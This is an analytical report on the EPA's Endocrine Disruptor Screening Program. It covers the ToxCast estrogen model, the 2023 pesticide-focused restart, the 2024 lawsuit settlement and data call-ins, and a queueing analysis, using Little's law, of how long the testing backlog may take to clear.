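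Research has also made the existing models cheaper to run. *Chemistry domain of applicability evaluation* examined a four-assay version of the estrogen model. According to the editorial *Next generation chemical risk assessment*, this version performed consistently well on chemicals with diverse structures, and a companion study looked for a smaller set of androgen assays. Using fewer assays could make new chemicals easier to screen, but it does not extend the models to other parts of the hormone system.

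The EPA promised to publish a white paper on the new methods by December 2021 but did not release a draft until January 19, 2023. According to a summary on JD Supra, the draft separated methods that could replace a Tier 1 assay from those useful only for setting priorities. In July 2026, the EPA's web page *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Chemical Screening and Testing Progress* still reported partial results for "over 1800 chemicals" and described models for other hormone pathways as future work.

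### Why 1,812 scores did not become 1,812 decisions

Browne and colleagues found that 133 of the chemicals were positive for activating the estrogen receptor, 276 were inconclusive and 1,403 showed no such activity. Even the last group had not passed Tier 1, because the model did not cover androgen or thyroid effects or changes in hormone production.

The herbicide linuron was one of the inactive reference chemicals for the estrogen receptor, and the model correctly gave it a score of zero. Yet after the full Tier 1 battery, the EPA recommended three Tier 2 studies for linuron, more than for any other chemical. None of the 49 List 1 chemicals with model data scored 0.1 or more, so the model would not have flagged any of them. Those 49 include at least 15 of the 18 chemicals that the EPA sent to Tier 2, since only three List 1 chemicals had no model data.

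A score of zero would by itself be weak evidence that a chemical qualifies for the legal exemption for substances with no estrogen-like effect, because a chemical can raise estrogen levels without binding to the receptor.

A positive score did not lead to a decision either. The EPA warned in its 2015 notice that activity in the model does not prove endocrine disruption, which only further testing such as Tier 2 can establish. The notice did not specify a score at which a chemical would move to Tier 2. The score also relates to a concentration in a laboratory dish. To judge the risk to people, the EPA would need to know how much of the chemical they take in and how their bodies absorb and break it down. Judson and colleagues were working on rapid estimates of both, but the estrogen model did not include them.

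The EPA expected the scores to enter the program through test orders. A company that received an order could cite an existing score, run the 18 automated assays itself or run the three older tests. But the EPA issued no orders for List 2, so companies had none to answer with a score.

Many of the 1,812 chemicals were also outside the core duty that Congress had set. The library included 387 active and 364 inert pesticide ingredients. For most of the other chemicals, testing was optional and depended on exposure through drinking water.

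The models did not speed up Tier 2, so a faster screen would mainly have lengthened the queue for it. The 133 positive chemicals were more than seven times as many as the 18 that the EPA had recommended for Tier 2 in 2015. Some of the 133 were drugs that the program would never test, but the agency was not ordering the wildlife studies even for the original 18.

### Better priorities or a reason to wait?

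The best argument for the models is that they let the EPA choose more sensibly which chemicals to test. It had picked Lists 1 and 2 without regard to evidence of hormonal effects. None of the 49 List 1 chemicals or 57 List 2 chemicals with model data had a positive estrogen score, while about 7 percent of the whole library did. If the EPA had started with the highest-scoring chemicals, it could have used its expensive animal tests on chemicals more likely to act as estrogens. It eventually used the scores to help rank pesticides for further testing.

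Researchers also used the data to predict the activity of untested chemicals. In *CERAPP*, 17 research groups used ToxCast results, mostly for a common set of 1,677 chemicals, to build models that predict estrogen activity from a molecule's structure. They applied the models to 32,464 structures. Such predictions are less certain than laboratory results, but they cost little and can help researchers decide what to test first.

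The Endocrine Society (2015), a professional association of hormone specialists, praised the EPA for developing a way to screen thousands of chemicals quickly. In an article from the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, Nicole Kleinstreuer, who helped validate the estrogen model, called the program an "excellent example" of a regulator using new methods.

Judson and colleagues noted that none of the most potent chemicals in their ranking was a surprise. The top ten included several steroid drugs, a close relative of bisphenol A and a fungal toxin already known to be estrogenic. The model was good at recognizing known estrogens, but it is less clear how many unknown ones it found.

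Critics object mainly that the EPA stopped screening chemicals with its validated methods while it developed the models. In 2011 the Inspector General had warned that the agency should plan to screen with those methods until it validated the ToxCast tests. *Failure to Launch* quotes this warning and applies it to the later methods, describing them as not yet validated. That description is fair for the thyroid and hormone production methods but too sweeping for the estrogen model, which had been through an extensive comparison and outside review by 2015.

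The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, supported the research in *EPN Comments on New Approach Methodologies in the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (2023) and wanted more of it. But it also asked the agency to require screening and testing that would lead to regulatory decisions.

The record since 2015 favors the critics on this point. That June, the EPA justified its turn to rapid methods partly by advances it thought likely within two years. Its press release, quoted by the industrial hygiene association AIHA (2015), said new models would provide alternatives for "the other eight tests" and that results for almost 3,000 chemicals would follow by fiscal year 2016. Eight years after the press release, the agency had replaced one of those tests.

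Holding back List 2 for two years would have been defensible if much cheaper tests had been likely to arrive within two years, but the 2015 notice set no date for returning to the old assays if the new ones were late. The EPA could also have combined the two by accepting the existing estrogen scores for the 57 List 2 chemicals and ordering only the other eight assays. At current prices, that would have saved about $127,000 per chemical, or 15 percent of the cost of the battery, and testing could have started in 2015.

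## The 2023 restart and the 2024 court settlement

In October 2023, facing a critical audit and a new lawsuit, the EPA announced that it would rebuild the program around the pesticide reviews it already conducts. It would make decisions without Tier 1 tests where it already had an adequate animal study. In late 2024 it ordered companies to submit hormone data on 24 pesticides by late 2028, and it settled the lawsuit.

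### What changed in October 2023

The EPA's plan in the 2023 Federal Register notice reverses the order of the two tiers. Staff first check whether the agency already has a suitable long animal study, and consider asking for Tier 1 tests only if it does not.

They look for the EPA's 1998 version of the two-generation reproduction study in rats, which added measurements that hormones influence. Soon afterwards, the EPA began requiring this version for every new conventional pesticide, a category that excludes biological products and ingredients used only against microbes. Tier 2 would require the same study for human estrogen and androgen effects. The EPA accepts the newer extended one-generation study in its place.

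So for some pesticides the EPA already had the Tier 2 data it needed on these human effects. It had not used them for the program because its pesticide office generally kept endocrine screening separate from its ordinary reviews. Under the 1998 rules a negative Tier 2 result overrides a positive Tier 1 result, so running the Tier 1 battery on these pesticides would rarely change a decision. The EPA made an exception for studies with ambiguous results.

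The agency also narrowed its immediate goal to the human effects of conventional active ingredients. It postponed work on wildlife effects, inert ingredients, and biological and antimicrobial pesticides.

The third change was that the EPA would generally demand missing data through data call-ins under the pesticide law instead of test orders under section 408(p). It would also announce its endocrine decisions as part of registration review. The White House budget office had already cleared these call-ins, which removed an obstacle the agency had faced when it drew up List 2.

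The EPA treats an application for a new pesticide as incomplete, and does not review it, unless it includes an updated reproduction study or equivalent data. A company therefore has to produce the data before it can sell a new pesticide, while an older one can stay on sale as the EPA works out what data are missing.

The EPA has a separate procedure for the thyroid. It asks for no more thyroid data if it already has a comparative thyroid assay or an extended one-generation study with thyroid measurements. Otherwise, staff examine the thyroid results in the rat studies that companies routinely submit, mainly the gland's weight and the condition of its tissue. They ask for no further thyroid data unless they find signs of harm, in which case an internal council considers whether to ask for more, usually a comparative thyroid assay. The EPA does not require that assay for every pesticide because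 it uses many animals, few laboratories can run it properly, and young pups yield very little blood for hormone tests.

This procedure could miss chemicals that lower thyroid hormone without visibly changing the gland. In 2018 the OECD added hormone measurements to two standard rat studies, but EPA rules let companies follow the agency's own guidelines, which do not require those measurements. Most applications for new pesticides still lacked them in 2023. The EPA was considering new thyroid requirements and planned to take them to its Scientific Advisory Panel in 2025.

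### Sorting 459 cases

The EPA sorted pesticides by registration review case. A case covers one or more active ingredients, and many cases for conventional pesticides cover only one. The numbers date from August 25, 2023, and the agency called them approximate.

| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Conventional pesticides in registration review with neither a final decision nor an endocrine decision | 459 |
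| Exempt from endocrine testing | −7 |
| On List 1, which the EPA handled separately | −49 |
| **Left to sort** | **403** |
| With an adequate reproduction study | 86 |
| Without one | 317 |

Of the 86 cases with an adequate study, 82 had the updated two-generation study and four had the extended one-generation study. The EPA expected to decide on estrogen and androgen effects in these cases without further tests.

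For the other 317, or 79 percent, the agency turned to the ToxCast models, which combine automated cell assays into a score for activity at the estrogen or androgen receptor:

| Group | Model result | Cases | Plan in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activity at one or both receptors | 30 | Data call-ins from spring 2024 |
| 2 | No score | 126 | Start drafting call-ins in 2025 |
| 3 | A score, but no activity | 161 | Take up during registration review |

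The EPA had never before used the scores to decide which pesticides to ask about first. Scores were available for 191 of the 317 cases, and 30 of the 191, about 16 percent, showed activity. The agency had compiled Lists 1 and 2 without considering evidence of hormonal effects, so the new rule clearly improved how it chose what to test.

Group 2 ranges from sulfur, iron salts and carbon dioxide to the herbicides dicamba and paraquat. A missing score is no evidence about a chemical either way. The EPA planned to exempt the ingredients that clearly have no estrogen-like effect, search for existing data on the others and then decide which needed tests.

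The reasoning for Group 3 is weaker. The EPA wrote that the data on these 161 cases "suggest no potential for estrogen or androgen activity". But the models do not cover hormone production, which is why the agency's list for Group 1 includes two tests that do.

On List 1, the full battery also detected signs of interaction in many chemicals that the estrogen model had not flagged, although the androgen model might have flagged some of them. A low score is a reasonable basis for reviewing a pesticide later, but a poor one for closing its case. The EPA said it would still examine each Group 3 case.

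### What Group 1 companies must supply

The EPA expected to require five Tier 1 tests or equivalent data for each Group 1 pesticide: the steroidogenesis and aromatase assays, which use no live animals, and the Hershberger, female pubertal and male pubertal assays in rats. The ToxCast models replace four of the other six assays in the battery, and the EPA left out the remaining two, the fish and tadpole assays, when it prioritized human effects.

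The five tests cost about $418,000 at the EPA's current prices, roughly half as much as the full battery. A company can instead submit an updated two-generation or extended one-generation study. The agency expects either study to settle the estrogen and androgen questions. The two-generation study costs about $560,000 at the same prices.

The choice between starting with Tier 1 and going straight to the reproduction study depends on how likely the EPA is to require that study anyway. The agency planned to word its call-ins so that it could require Tier 2 studies after seeing the Tier 1 results. If it does so for a share *p* of the pesticides, starting with Tier 1 costs an average of $418,000 + *p* × $560,000. This is less than the $560,000 for the reproduction study alone only if *p* is below about 25 percent. The EPA chose these pesticides because they had already shown activity, so *p*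 could well be higher, and many companies could save money by going straight to the reproduction study.

Skipping Tier 1 would also give the EPA better evidence, because the reproduction study covers development before birth and shows the dose at which harm begins. The study's main drawbacks are the number of animals it needs and the time it takes. For Group 1, the automated models have in effect become the screen, and the five Tier 1 tests are an optional middle stage.

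### Three ways to close a case

The EPA listed three situations in which it would declare that it had done what section 408(p) requires to protect people from a pesticide's hormonal effects:

1. The harm that appears at the lowest dose is not hormonal. A limit that protects people from that harm also protects them from any hormonal effects at higher doses.
2. The agency exempts the ingredient because it does not expect an estrogen-like effect in humans. It did this for citric acid in 2023.
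3. A hormonal effect is the most sensitive one, and the EPA sets the exposure limit to prevent it. Its example was fipronil, an insecticide that affects the thyroid.

The law does not require the EPA to publish these declarations, but the agency promised to do so because its past decisions had often omitted them. In those cases, the agency set limits strict enough to cover hormonal effects without stating whether they did.

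Some of the progress under the new plan will therefore consist of explaining old decisions, which is still useful because it lets outsiders check the reasoning. The first route needs the most checking because it depends on whether the earlier studies measured hormonal effects well enough to show the dose at which those effects begin. The updated reproduction study is much better for this than the pre-1998 versions, which probably left out some of the relevant measurements.

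Fipronil also shows that the sorting rule can overlook thyroid effects. The EPA put the pesticide in Group 3 because it showed no activity at the estrogen or androgen receptor, although the agency already knew that it affects the thyroid. The EPA bases most of its risk assessment for fipronil on thyroid effects, so the low priority does not leave people unprotected. But if a pesticide's thyroid effects were less well known, the EPA would get no warning of them from the grouping.

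### The lawsuit and the settlement

The lawsuit began on December 20, 2022, according to Law360's *Alianza Nacional de Campesinas, et al v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The plaintiffs were Alianza Nacional de Campesinas, an organization of women farmworkers, and five other farmworker, food safety and environmental health groups. They argued that the EPA had failed to carry out the screening program and that a federal court could review this failure under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act.

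The two sides reached a tentative deal in 2024. The EPA announced it on October 11 in its *Proposed Partial Settlement Agreement and Consent Decree* (2024), took comments until November 12 and finalized it on December 12.

The deal combines a consent decree, which a court can enforce, with a settlement agreement, which may leave the plaintiffs with weaker remedies, as the 2001 endocrine agreement did. In its 2024 notice, the EPA said the package established "commitments and/or deadlines" but did not specify which promises belonged to the decree.

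The fullest public account of the terms comes from one of the plaintiffs. According to Center for Food Safety's *Victory! EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine-Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), the EPA agreed to:

- collect data on pesticides and assess their endocrine effects over the next five years, through registration review or the approval of new products
- complete endocrine assessments for 86 pesticides over the next ten years
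- give farmworkers a chance to say which pesticides should come first
- publish regular updates on its progress

The promise of 86 assessments may be less ambitious than it appears, because 86 is also the number of cases that already had an adequate reproduction study in August 2023. The Center for Food Safety did not name the 86 pesticides, so the match does not prove that they are the same, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence. EPA's October 2024 announcement described the settlement as consistent with the 2023 plan, which called for deciding the cases with adequate studies from existing data (EPA, 2024).

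The EPA updated its list of pesticides with adequate data in September 2024. It later recognized that acetochlor, a Group 1 herbicide, already had an adequate study, so the number of cases with one had probably changed by the time of the settlement, though the parties could still have used the original count.

If the two groups are the same, the EPA has promised fewer than nine assessments a year for pesticides whose estrogen and androgen data it already holds. The 317 cases without an adequate study would fall outside the ten-year target, although Group 1 data collection would continue under the five-year commitment. A deadline for the easier cases is still useful because Congress never set one for finishing any number of pesticides, but it puts little pressure on the agency to obtain the missing data.

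### The 24 data call-ins

The EPA had hoped to begin sending Group 1 data call-ins in spring 2024. It sent the first on September 30, and by November 25 it had issued them for 24 chemicals, according to its announcement of the final settlement. Recipients could supply the data, cite existing data or request a waiver, and had 90 days to respond.

The agency tracks the responses in EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Data Call-In (DCI) Notices*, a web page that it set up as part of the settlement. In a version with entries up to spring 2025, the page covers 33 chemicals:

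| What happened to the chemical | Number |
|---|---|
| The EPA issued a data call-in | 24 |
| The EPA removed it from Group 1 | 4 |
| The company was canceling the product voluntarily | 1 |
| The EPA had listed no call-in yet | 4 |

The EPA removed acetochlor because a company had submitted an updated reproduction study, and the agency had reviewed it, before the 2023 plan came out. The original sorting had missed that study. Other cases among the 317 may also have suitable studies in the files, which is a good reason to search before demanding new ones.

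The EPA dropped fenitrothion because no company has a US registration for it, although the agency allows residues of it on imported food. A data call-in works by threatening a company's registration, so it can't compel testing of a chemical that no company has registered. Section 408(p) also lets the EPA order importers of a substance to test it, and the agency might have been able to use that power here. By relying on call-ins, the EPA leaves unused some of the authority that Congress gave the program.

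The table below groups the 24 chemicals with call-ins by how companies responded. A chemical appears in a row if at least one company gave that response. It can appear in several rows because companies gave different answers, and some gave more than one.

| Response | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| Asked the EPA to waive data | 18 |
| Submitted or cited an existing study | 12 |
| Offered or agreed to share costs | 8 |
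| Said it was developing new data | 6 |
| Chose to cancel a registration | 5 |

The six chemicals for which a company was developing data were dimethomorph, fenbuconazole, pendimethalin, prallethrin, rotenone and tetraconazole. A company had also asked for a waiver for three of them (dimethomorph, prallethrin and tetraconazole), so new studies may cover only part of what the EPA requested.

Most of the cancellations involved one company among several, so the pesticide itself could stay on the market. Bromuconazole was the exception, because the only company that received the call-in chose to cancel.

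As in 2009, the number of notices is a poor guide to the amount of testing. The disinfectant DDAC has about 185 entries in the table, compared with 47 for the other 23 chemicals combined. Most of the DDAC companies claimed a "generic data exemption", which lets a company that buys its active ingredient from a registered supplier rely on the supplier's data. Several others offered to share costs and one submitted an existing study, but none said it was developing new data.

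Many of the waiver requests came with an existing study, and the EPA had invited companies to explain why new data were unnecessary, so the requests do not show that companies were evading the tests. For bensulide, fenhexamid, hydramethylnon and imazalil sulfate, however, the companies asked for waivers without offering any data.

In the version of the table with entries up to spring 2025, the EPA had left the response status blank for all 24 chemicals, with no accepted study and no ruling on a waiver. The data are due between September 30 and November 22, 2028, four years after the EPA issued each call-in. In 2009, it gave companies two years for the full Tier 1 battery. The extra time makes sense if companies choose the long reproduction study. But a company waiting for a ruling on a waiver has little reason to start testing. If the EPA took until 2027 to refuse one, the company could reasonably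 ask for more time, which would delay the results further.

### Groups 2 and 3 in 2026

Progress on the other two groups has been slow. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* gives the position on March 31, 2026, for groups that began with 287 cases:

| Status | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| Data call-in issued | Tolclofos-methyl |
| Enough data to make an endocrine decision | 4-CPA, ancymidol, DEET |
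| Exempt | Propionic acid and its salts, urea sulfate |
| Removed because it is a biological pesticide | Soap salts |
| No status listed | All others |

The EPA issued the call-in for tolclofos-methyl on January 26, 2026. The three pesticides with enough data were ready for a decision but had not yet received one. Fipronil still had no status listed nearly two and a half years after the EPA used it as an example of a case it could close by regulating a hormonal effect.

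This is hard to reconcile with EPA's October 2024 announcement that it had "started issuing" call-ins for endocrine data on other conventional pesticides during registration review. The agency may have meant pesticides outside these groups. For pesticides within them, it listed only one call-in, dated 15 months after the announcement.

In practice, the EPA has also come to treat Group 2 more like Group 3. In 2023 it called the Group 2 pesticides high priorities, second only to Group 1, and expected to start drafting their call-ins in 2025. By 2026 it generally intended to handle Groups 2 and 3 through the regular registration review schedule.

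The EPA started endocrine work on most older pesticides too late to fit the registration review schedule. As of 2023, it had until October 2026 to review pesticides registered before October 2007, including about 154 of the 161 Group 3 cases. Most of these reviews had already passed the stage at which the EPA normally asks for data. The agency's policy is to include an endocrine decision in every final review decision. If a Group 3 pesticide needs new tests, following that policy would delay the final decision until long after October 2026.

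The change of administration in 2025 did not formally end the plan. In a July 2025 presentation, EPA (2025) listed the pesticide office's priorities, which included "integrating EDSP decisions and data needs" into pesticide decisions. As of its August 19, 2026 update, the program's home page, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)*, still directed readers to the 2023 strategies.

### A narrower task

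Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024) called the restart a "significant scaling back of the original EDSP". The former EPA staff in this group still generally agreed with the steps, because the agency had too few resources to do everything at once. They also noted that the thyroid and other hormone systems would get less attention until faster tests became available.

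The EPA gave two main reasons for limiting the tests it would demand. The first was that when it already has adequate Tier 2 data, Tier 1 tests would use money and animals without changing the decision. This is convincing for the 86 cases with an adequate study. Regulators can set a safe limit for a chemical without knowing its mechanism, which Tier 1 would help explain. The argument does not apply to the 317 other cases, most of which need at least a closer look at their older data.

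The duplication argument also applies only to mammals, because a rat reproduction study cannot replace the fish and frog tests in either tier. The EPA postponed those tests for other reasons: its resources were limited, the science was less developed for most wildlife, it was already working to reduce wildlife's exposure to pesticides, and the statute requires screening only for effects in humans.

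However, the distinction between required and voluntary work does not justify all of the narrowing. Section 408(p) requires the testing of "all pesticide chemicals", including inert ingredients, and makes no exception for biological or antimicrobial products. The EPA postponed these too, on the grounds that they vary more widely in their chemistry and uses and that most registered active ingredients are conventional. These are practical reasons for starting with conventional pesticides, but the remaining work is still required, and the EPA set no date for it in the 2023 notice.

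Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) commented on a separate EPA list of drinking water contaminants that may need regulation. Pew supported using estrogen and androgen receptor activity to help choose chemicals, but warned against relying on it alone because endocrine disruptors can cause harm in many other ways. It suggested that the EPA also consult authoritative lists of possible endocrine disruptors. Checking the 287 cases in Groups 2 and 3 against existing lists would also help. It would cost much less than testing them, and could identify pesticides that affect the thyroid or hormone production and deserve higher priority.

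The EPA's second reason was its fear that an immediate demand for tests on hundreds of pesticides would overwhelm laboratories. This is a sound reason to spread the work out, particularly since laboratories had lost practice in the pubertal assays after List 1. But the demand so far has been small. If companies ran all five tests on all 24 chemicals, laboratories would complete 48 pubertal studies in four years, or 12 a year, compared with up to 104 in two years, or 52 a year, for List 1. Because companies are developing new data on only six chemicals, the total may be no more than 12.

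A shortage of EPA staff is a more plausible constraint, since the agency has to rule on waiver requests and review every study it receives. It cited limited resources as its reason for holding back the Group 2 call-ins in 2023. Even so, it issued call-ins for 24 chemicals in two months. At 24 a year, it could cover all 126 Group 2 cases in a little over five years, or sooner if exemptions and existing data removed some of them. A steady flow would also give laboratories a reason to keep their staff trained and their data on untreated rats up to date.

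## Calculating the throughput and the backlog

By the simplest count, 1,263 registered pesticides had not been through Tier 1 at the end of 2020. At 25 a year, the EPA would need about 50 years to screen them all, or about 260 years if the number of registered pesticides kept growing as it had since 1999. Both estimates are too high for conventional pesticides, because many newer ones already have the animal data that Tier 2 would require. Even a much smaller backlog will not clear unless the EPA deals with chemicals as fast as Tier 1 flags them.

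### A queue with two stages

A tiered program works like two service counters in a row. Chemicals arrive at the first counter, Tier 1, at a rate of *λ* a year. Tier 1 can complete at most *μ*₁ chemicals a year, and Tier 2 at most *μ*₂. A share *p* of the chemicals that complete Tier 1 escalate to Tier 2, and the rest leave with a final decision.

At each stage, the backlog grows by arrivals minus completions. If the two stages actually complete *x*₁ and *x*₂ chemicals in a year, then:

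Change in the Tier 1 backlog = *λ* − *x*₁

Change in the Tier 2 backlog = *p* × *x*₁ − *x*₂

Tier 2 keeps up only if its capacity, *μ*₂, is at least *p* × *x*₁. If Tier 1 screens 100 chemicals a year and flags 35, Tier 2 must be able to test at least 35 a year. If it can test only 10, its backlog grows by 25 a year, however good the screen is. In practice, Tier 2 also needs some spare capacity, because a stage that always runs at its limit cannot clear the backlog left by a bad year.

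The throughput of the whole program is the number of chemicals that reach a final decision in a year, which is (1 − *p*) × *x*₁ + *x*₂. A faster screen increases the first term but also sends more chemicals to Tier 2.

### Little's law

A theorem known as Little's law connects the size of a queue with the time spent in it:

*L* = *λW*

*L* is the average number of items in the system, *λ* is their arrival rate and *W* is the average time an item spends there. In a steady state, items leave as fast as they arrive, so *λ* is also the completion rate. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a chip factory that starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress on average, so a wafer takes about 45 days on average.

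Suppose *N* chemicals pass through a program in *T* years and together spend *A* chemical-years waiting. The arrival rate is *N*/*T* and the average wait is *A*/*N*. Their product is *A*/*T*, the average number waiting, which proves Little's law. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) shows that the result is exact for any period that begins and ends with an empty system, even if items arrive irregularly. But it describes what has already happened and is not a forecast.

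If the system is never empty, the law holds only approximately and under three conditions. Every item that enters must eventually leave, the backlog must be about the same size at the end of the period as at the start, and the average age of the items in it must stay constant.

Little and Graves illustrate the third condition with a shop that stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week. The law suggests that a doll waits 50 weeks for a buyer. But one in ten dolls supplied wears a mauve hat, which customers dislike, so these dolls stay on the shelf. After five years they make up about half the stock. The other dolls sell in less than 50 weeks, while those in mauve hats may wait decades.

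The EPA's program met none of the three conditions. The backlog grew, the chemicals in it got older, and the pesticides flagged for wildlife studies stayed in the queue. Dividing the backlog by the completion rate therefore shows the scale of the problem but does not predict how long any particular pesticide will wait.

### The program's rates

The EPA published all 52 of its Tier 1 conclusions on one day in June 2015, so the program's throughput depends on the start date used to calculate it. The pesticide counts in the table come from the EPA Office of Inspector General.

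| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 verdicts, counted from the 1996 law | 52 in 18.9 years | 2.8 a year |
| Tier 1 verdicts, counted from the first test orders | 52 in 5.7 years | 9 a year |
| Growth in registered pesticides, 1999 to 2020 | From 890 to 1,315 in 21 years | 20 a year |

Even at the higher rate, the number of unscreened pesticides would grow by about 11 a year. Final decisions came more slowly than verdicts, because only 34 of the 52 chemicals needed no further tests. That is six final decisions a year, counting from the first test orders.

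The House committee's request for 25 test orders a year offers a more ambitious pace. At List 1's average of about four orders per active ingredient, 25 orders might cover only six pesticides. A more generous reading is 25 chemicals a year. The time needed to clear the backlog is then:

Years to clear = backlog ÷ (completions per year − arrivals per year)

At 25 chemicals a year, clearing the backlog of 1,263 would take about 50 years if no new chemicals arrived. With 20.2 arrivals a year, the backlog shrinks by only 4.8 a year, and clearing it takes about 260 years.

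The longer figure is very sensitive to the pace of screening, because the backlog shrinks each year only by the small difference between the number of chemicals screened and the number added. At 30 chemicals a year instead of 25, the time falls by half, to about 130 years. At 20 a year, the backlog never clears.

The formula also gives the pace needed to meet a deadline. To clear the backlog within one 15-year cycle of registration review, the EPA would have to screen about 104 chemicals a year, 84 from the backlog and 20 new ones. At the agency's estimate of 677 staff hours per chemical, this would take about 35 full-time reviewers. The 20 new chemicals alone would take about seven reviewers, and in 2021 the program had about four.

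Tier 2 would have fallen behind much faster. At the 2015 rate of 18 in 52, screening 25 chemicals a year would send about nine a year to Tier 2. In the five and a half years after the 2015 results, the EPA requested Tier 2 studies on only two pesticides. At these rates, the Tier 2 backlog would have grown by more than 80 chemicals in ten years, even as the Tier 1 backlog shrank.

### What each change does alone

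The table below compares several ways to speed up the program. The baseline program receives 20.2 chemicals a year, screens 25 and flags 35 percent of them. It completes Tier 2 testing for four chemicals a year, which is more than the EPA managed. Each of the other rows makes one change to this baseline.

| Change | Final decisions per year | Change in Tier 1 backlog per year | Change in Tier 2 backlog per year |
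|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | −4.8 | +4.7 |
| Screen ten times faster | 167.5 | −229.8 | +82.5 |
| Double Tier 2 capacity | 24.3 | −4.8 | +0.7 |
| Halve *p* | 24.7 | −4.8 | +0.3 |
| Send five more chemicals a year straight to Tier 2 for new studies | 20.3 | −9.8 | +9.7 |
| Decide five more a year from existing Tier 2 data | 25.3 | −9.8 | +4.7 |

The faster screen has by far the largest effect on final decisions. It would clear the Tier 1 backlog in five and a half years and give about 900 chemicals a final decision. About 450 flagged chemicals, the ones with the most evidence against them, would still need Tier 2 testing, which would take more than a century at four a year.

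The table also assumes that the faster screen can clear a chemical by itself. The EPA's automated models can't, because they cover only part of the hormone system. In 2021 the agency said it had started work to collect receptor data on another 250 to 750 pesticides, but such data don't increase throughput until the EPA uses them to make decisions.

Doubling Tier 2 capacity and halving *p* have almost the same effect, because the result depends on the ratio between them. At the EPA's actual pace, though, doubling capacity would have produced studies on four pesticides instead of two in five and a half years.

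The agency can lower *p* by resolving some flags from existing data, as it did in 2015. It could also demand stronger evidence before it flags a chemical, but then it would miss more of the harmful ones.

Sending chemicals directly to Tier 2 helps only if Tier 2 has spare capacity. If every chemical sent this way needs a new study, the change just moves five chemicals a year from one queue to the other, and the EPA makes no more decisions than before. The EPA can make five more decisions a year if adequate studies are already on file, because it only has to review them. The 2023 plan relies mainly on existing studies.

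### Working time and waiting time

A chemical can spend years in a program while nobody works on it. For the 17 pesticides that the EPA flagged for wildlife studies, the dates Cowles and Dix give can be used to separate the time spent working from the time spent waiting.

| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 to early 2012 | Companies ran the Tier 1 tests, and during 2010 the EPA reviewed the existing data they offered instead | 2 years per order |
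| January 2012 to October 2013 | The EPA evaluated each assay | 22 months |
| November 2013 to December 2014 | The EPA weighed the evidence on each chemical | 14 months |
| January to June 2015 | The EPA revised its assessments | 6 months |
| July 2015 to July 2026 | The pesticides waited for Tier 2 wildlife orders | 11 years |

The last row covers about two-thirds of the time since the first test orders. If the Tier 1 tests had taken no time, these pesticides would have reached the same point two years earlier and then waited for the same orders.

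The earlier stages also included waiting. The EPA estimated that each chemical needed about four months of one person's time, but the files spent three and a half years in review, partly because the agency moved all 52 chemicals through review together.

Little's law works well for this batch because almost no other List 1 files were under review when it began or ended. The agency completed 52 reviews in three and a half years, or about 15 a year, and the average chemical waited that whole time. If the agency had worked at the same pace but finished and published the reviews one by one, the average wait would have been about 21 months, without extra staff.

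Reviewing the chemicals in a batch helped the EPA's committees judge them consistently. But the committees could have set their standards on the first ten or so and then applied them to the rest. Instead, the 20 chemicals with no sign of hormonal interaction had to wait for the difficult ones.

Long queues can also create work. Little describes computer servers that slow down as requests pile up, because they use more of their capacity to keep track of the queue. Similarly, while the wildlife orders were pending, EPA staff spent time re-evaluating results they had already judged in 2015.

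### How well the projections hold up

The weakest part of the 260-year projection is its arrival rate, which counts every new pesticide as another chemical that needs testing. But according to the 2023 Federal Register notice, new conventional pesticides have come with an adequate reproduction study for more than a decade. They still need a decision on their hormonal effects, but they rarely need new estrogen or androgen tests. If all new pesticides came with such a study, almost none would join the testing queue, and the projection would drop to about 50 years.

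In 2021 the Inspector General recommended that the EPA consider a similar fix, making Tier 1 tests or approved alternatives a standard requirement for pesticide registration so that new products would stop adding to the backlog. For conventional pesticides, the reproduction study already provided much of the same information, but the Inspector General did not count it when comparing registrations with Tier 1 orders.

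The starting backlog of 1,263 is also too large for some purposes because it combines conventional pesticides with biological and antimicrobial products, some of which may qualify for an exemption. If the agency completed 25 cases a year and no new ones arrived, it could finish the 317 conventional cases that lack an adequate reproduction study in about 13 years.

That estimate is too optimistic for the whole task because it leaves out wildlife effects and inert ingredients, and because a case can include several active ingredients. Still, most of the gap between 13 years and 260 years comes from what one counts as waiting rather than how fast the laboratories work.

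The historical rates have a different problem, because the program worked in one large batch. It produced 52 verdicts in 2015 and none before then. The rate of 2.8 a year includes the 13 years before the first orders, which the EPA spent largely on validating tests it would not have to validate again. Nine a year is a better estimate of how quickly the EPA would have completed a second batch.

The agency could also have overlapped the batches, with companies testing List 2 while its staff reviewed List 1. The slowest stage, the EPA's review, would then have limited throughput to about 15 chemicals a year, still fewer than the 20 new pesticides a year in the Inspector General's count.

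The EPA sent out the 24 Group 1 data call-ins within two months of the restart, but by the end of March 2026 its tracking table for Groups 2 and 3 showed a status for only seven of the original 287 cases. That is about three a year since October 2023, and at that rate the other 280 would take almost a century.

This projection could also be far too long, because many registration reviews were due in October 2026 and the EPA's policy is to include an endocrine decision in each final review decision. For example, the EPA released its final decision on 4-CPA, which growers use to restrict the roots of mung bean sprouts, on September 28, 2026 (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*). The tracking table had listed 4-CPA as ready for an endocrine decision six months earlier. If the EPA keeps to its policy, a rush of reviews around the deadline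 could close many cases at once.

### What a year of delay costs

The harm a backlog causes depends on what companies may do with a chemical while its assessment is unfinished. A company can't sell a new pesticide until the EPA registers it, so it has good reason to submit its data promptly and press for a decision. A delay may also hurt farmers if the new product is better or safer than what they already use.

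The maker of an older pesticide, by contrast, has an incentive to delay, because it can keep selling the pesticide during the review and put off paying for tests. If the pesticide disrupts hormones at the levels people or wildlife encounter, the delay prolongs the harm to them.

The expected harm from delaying an older pesticide's assessment by one more year is roughly *q* × *h*, where *q* is the chance that a finished assessment would lead to tighter limits and *h* is the harm that those limits would prevent in a year. If the current limit is already strict enough to prevent hormonal effects, *h* is zero and the public loses little except information.

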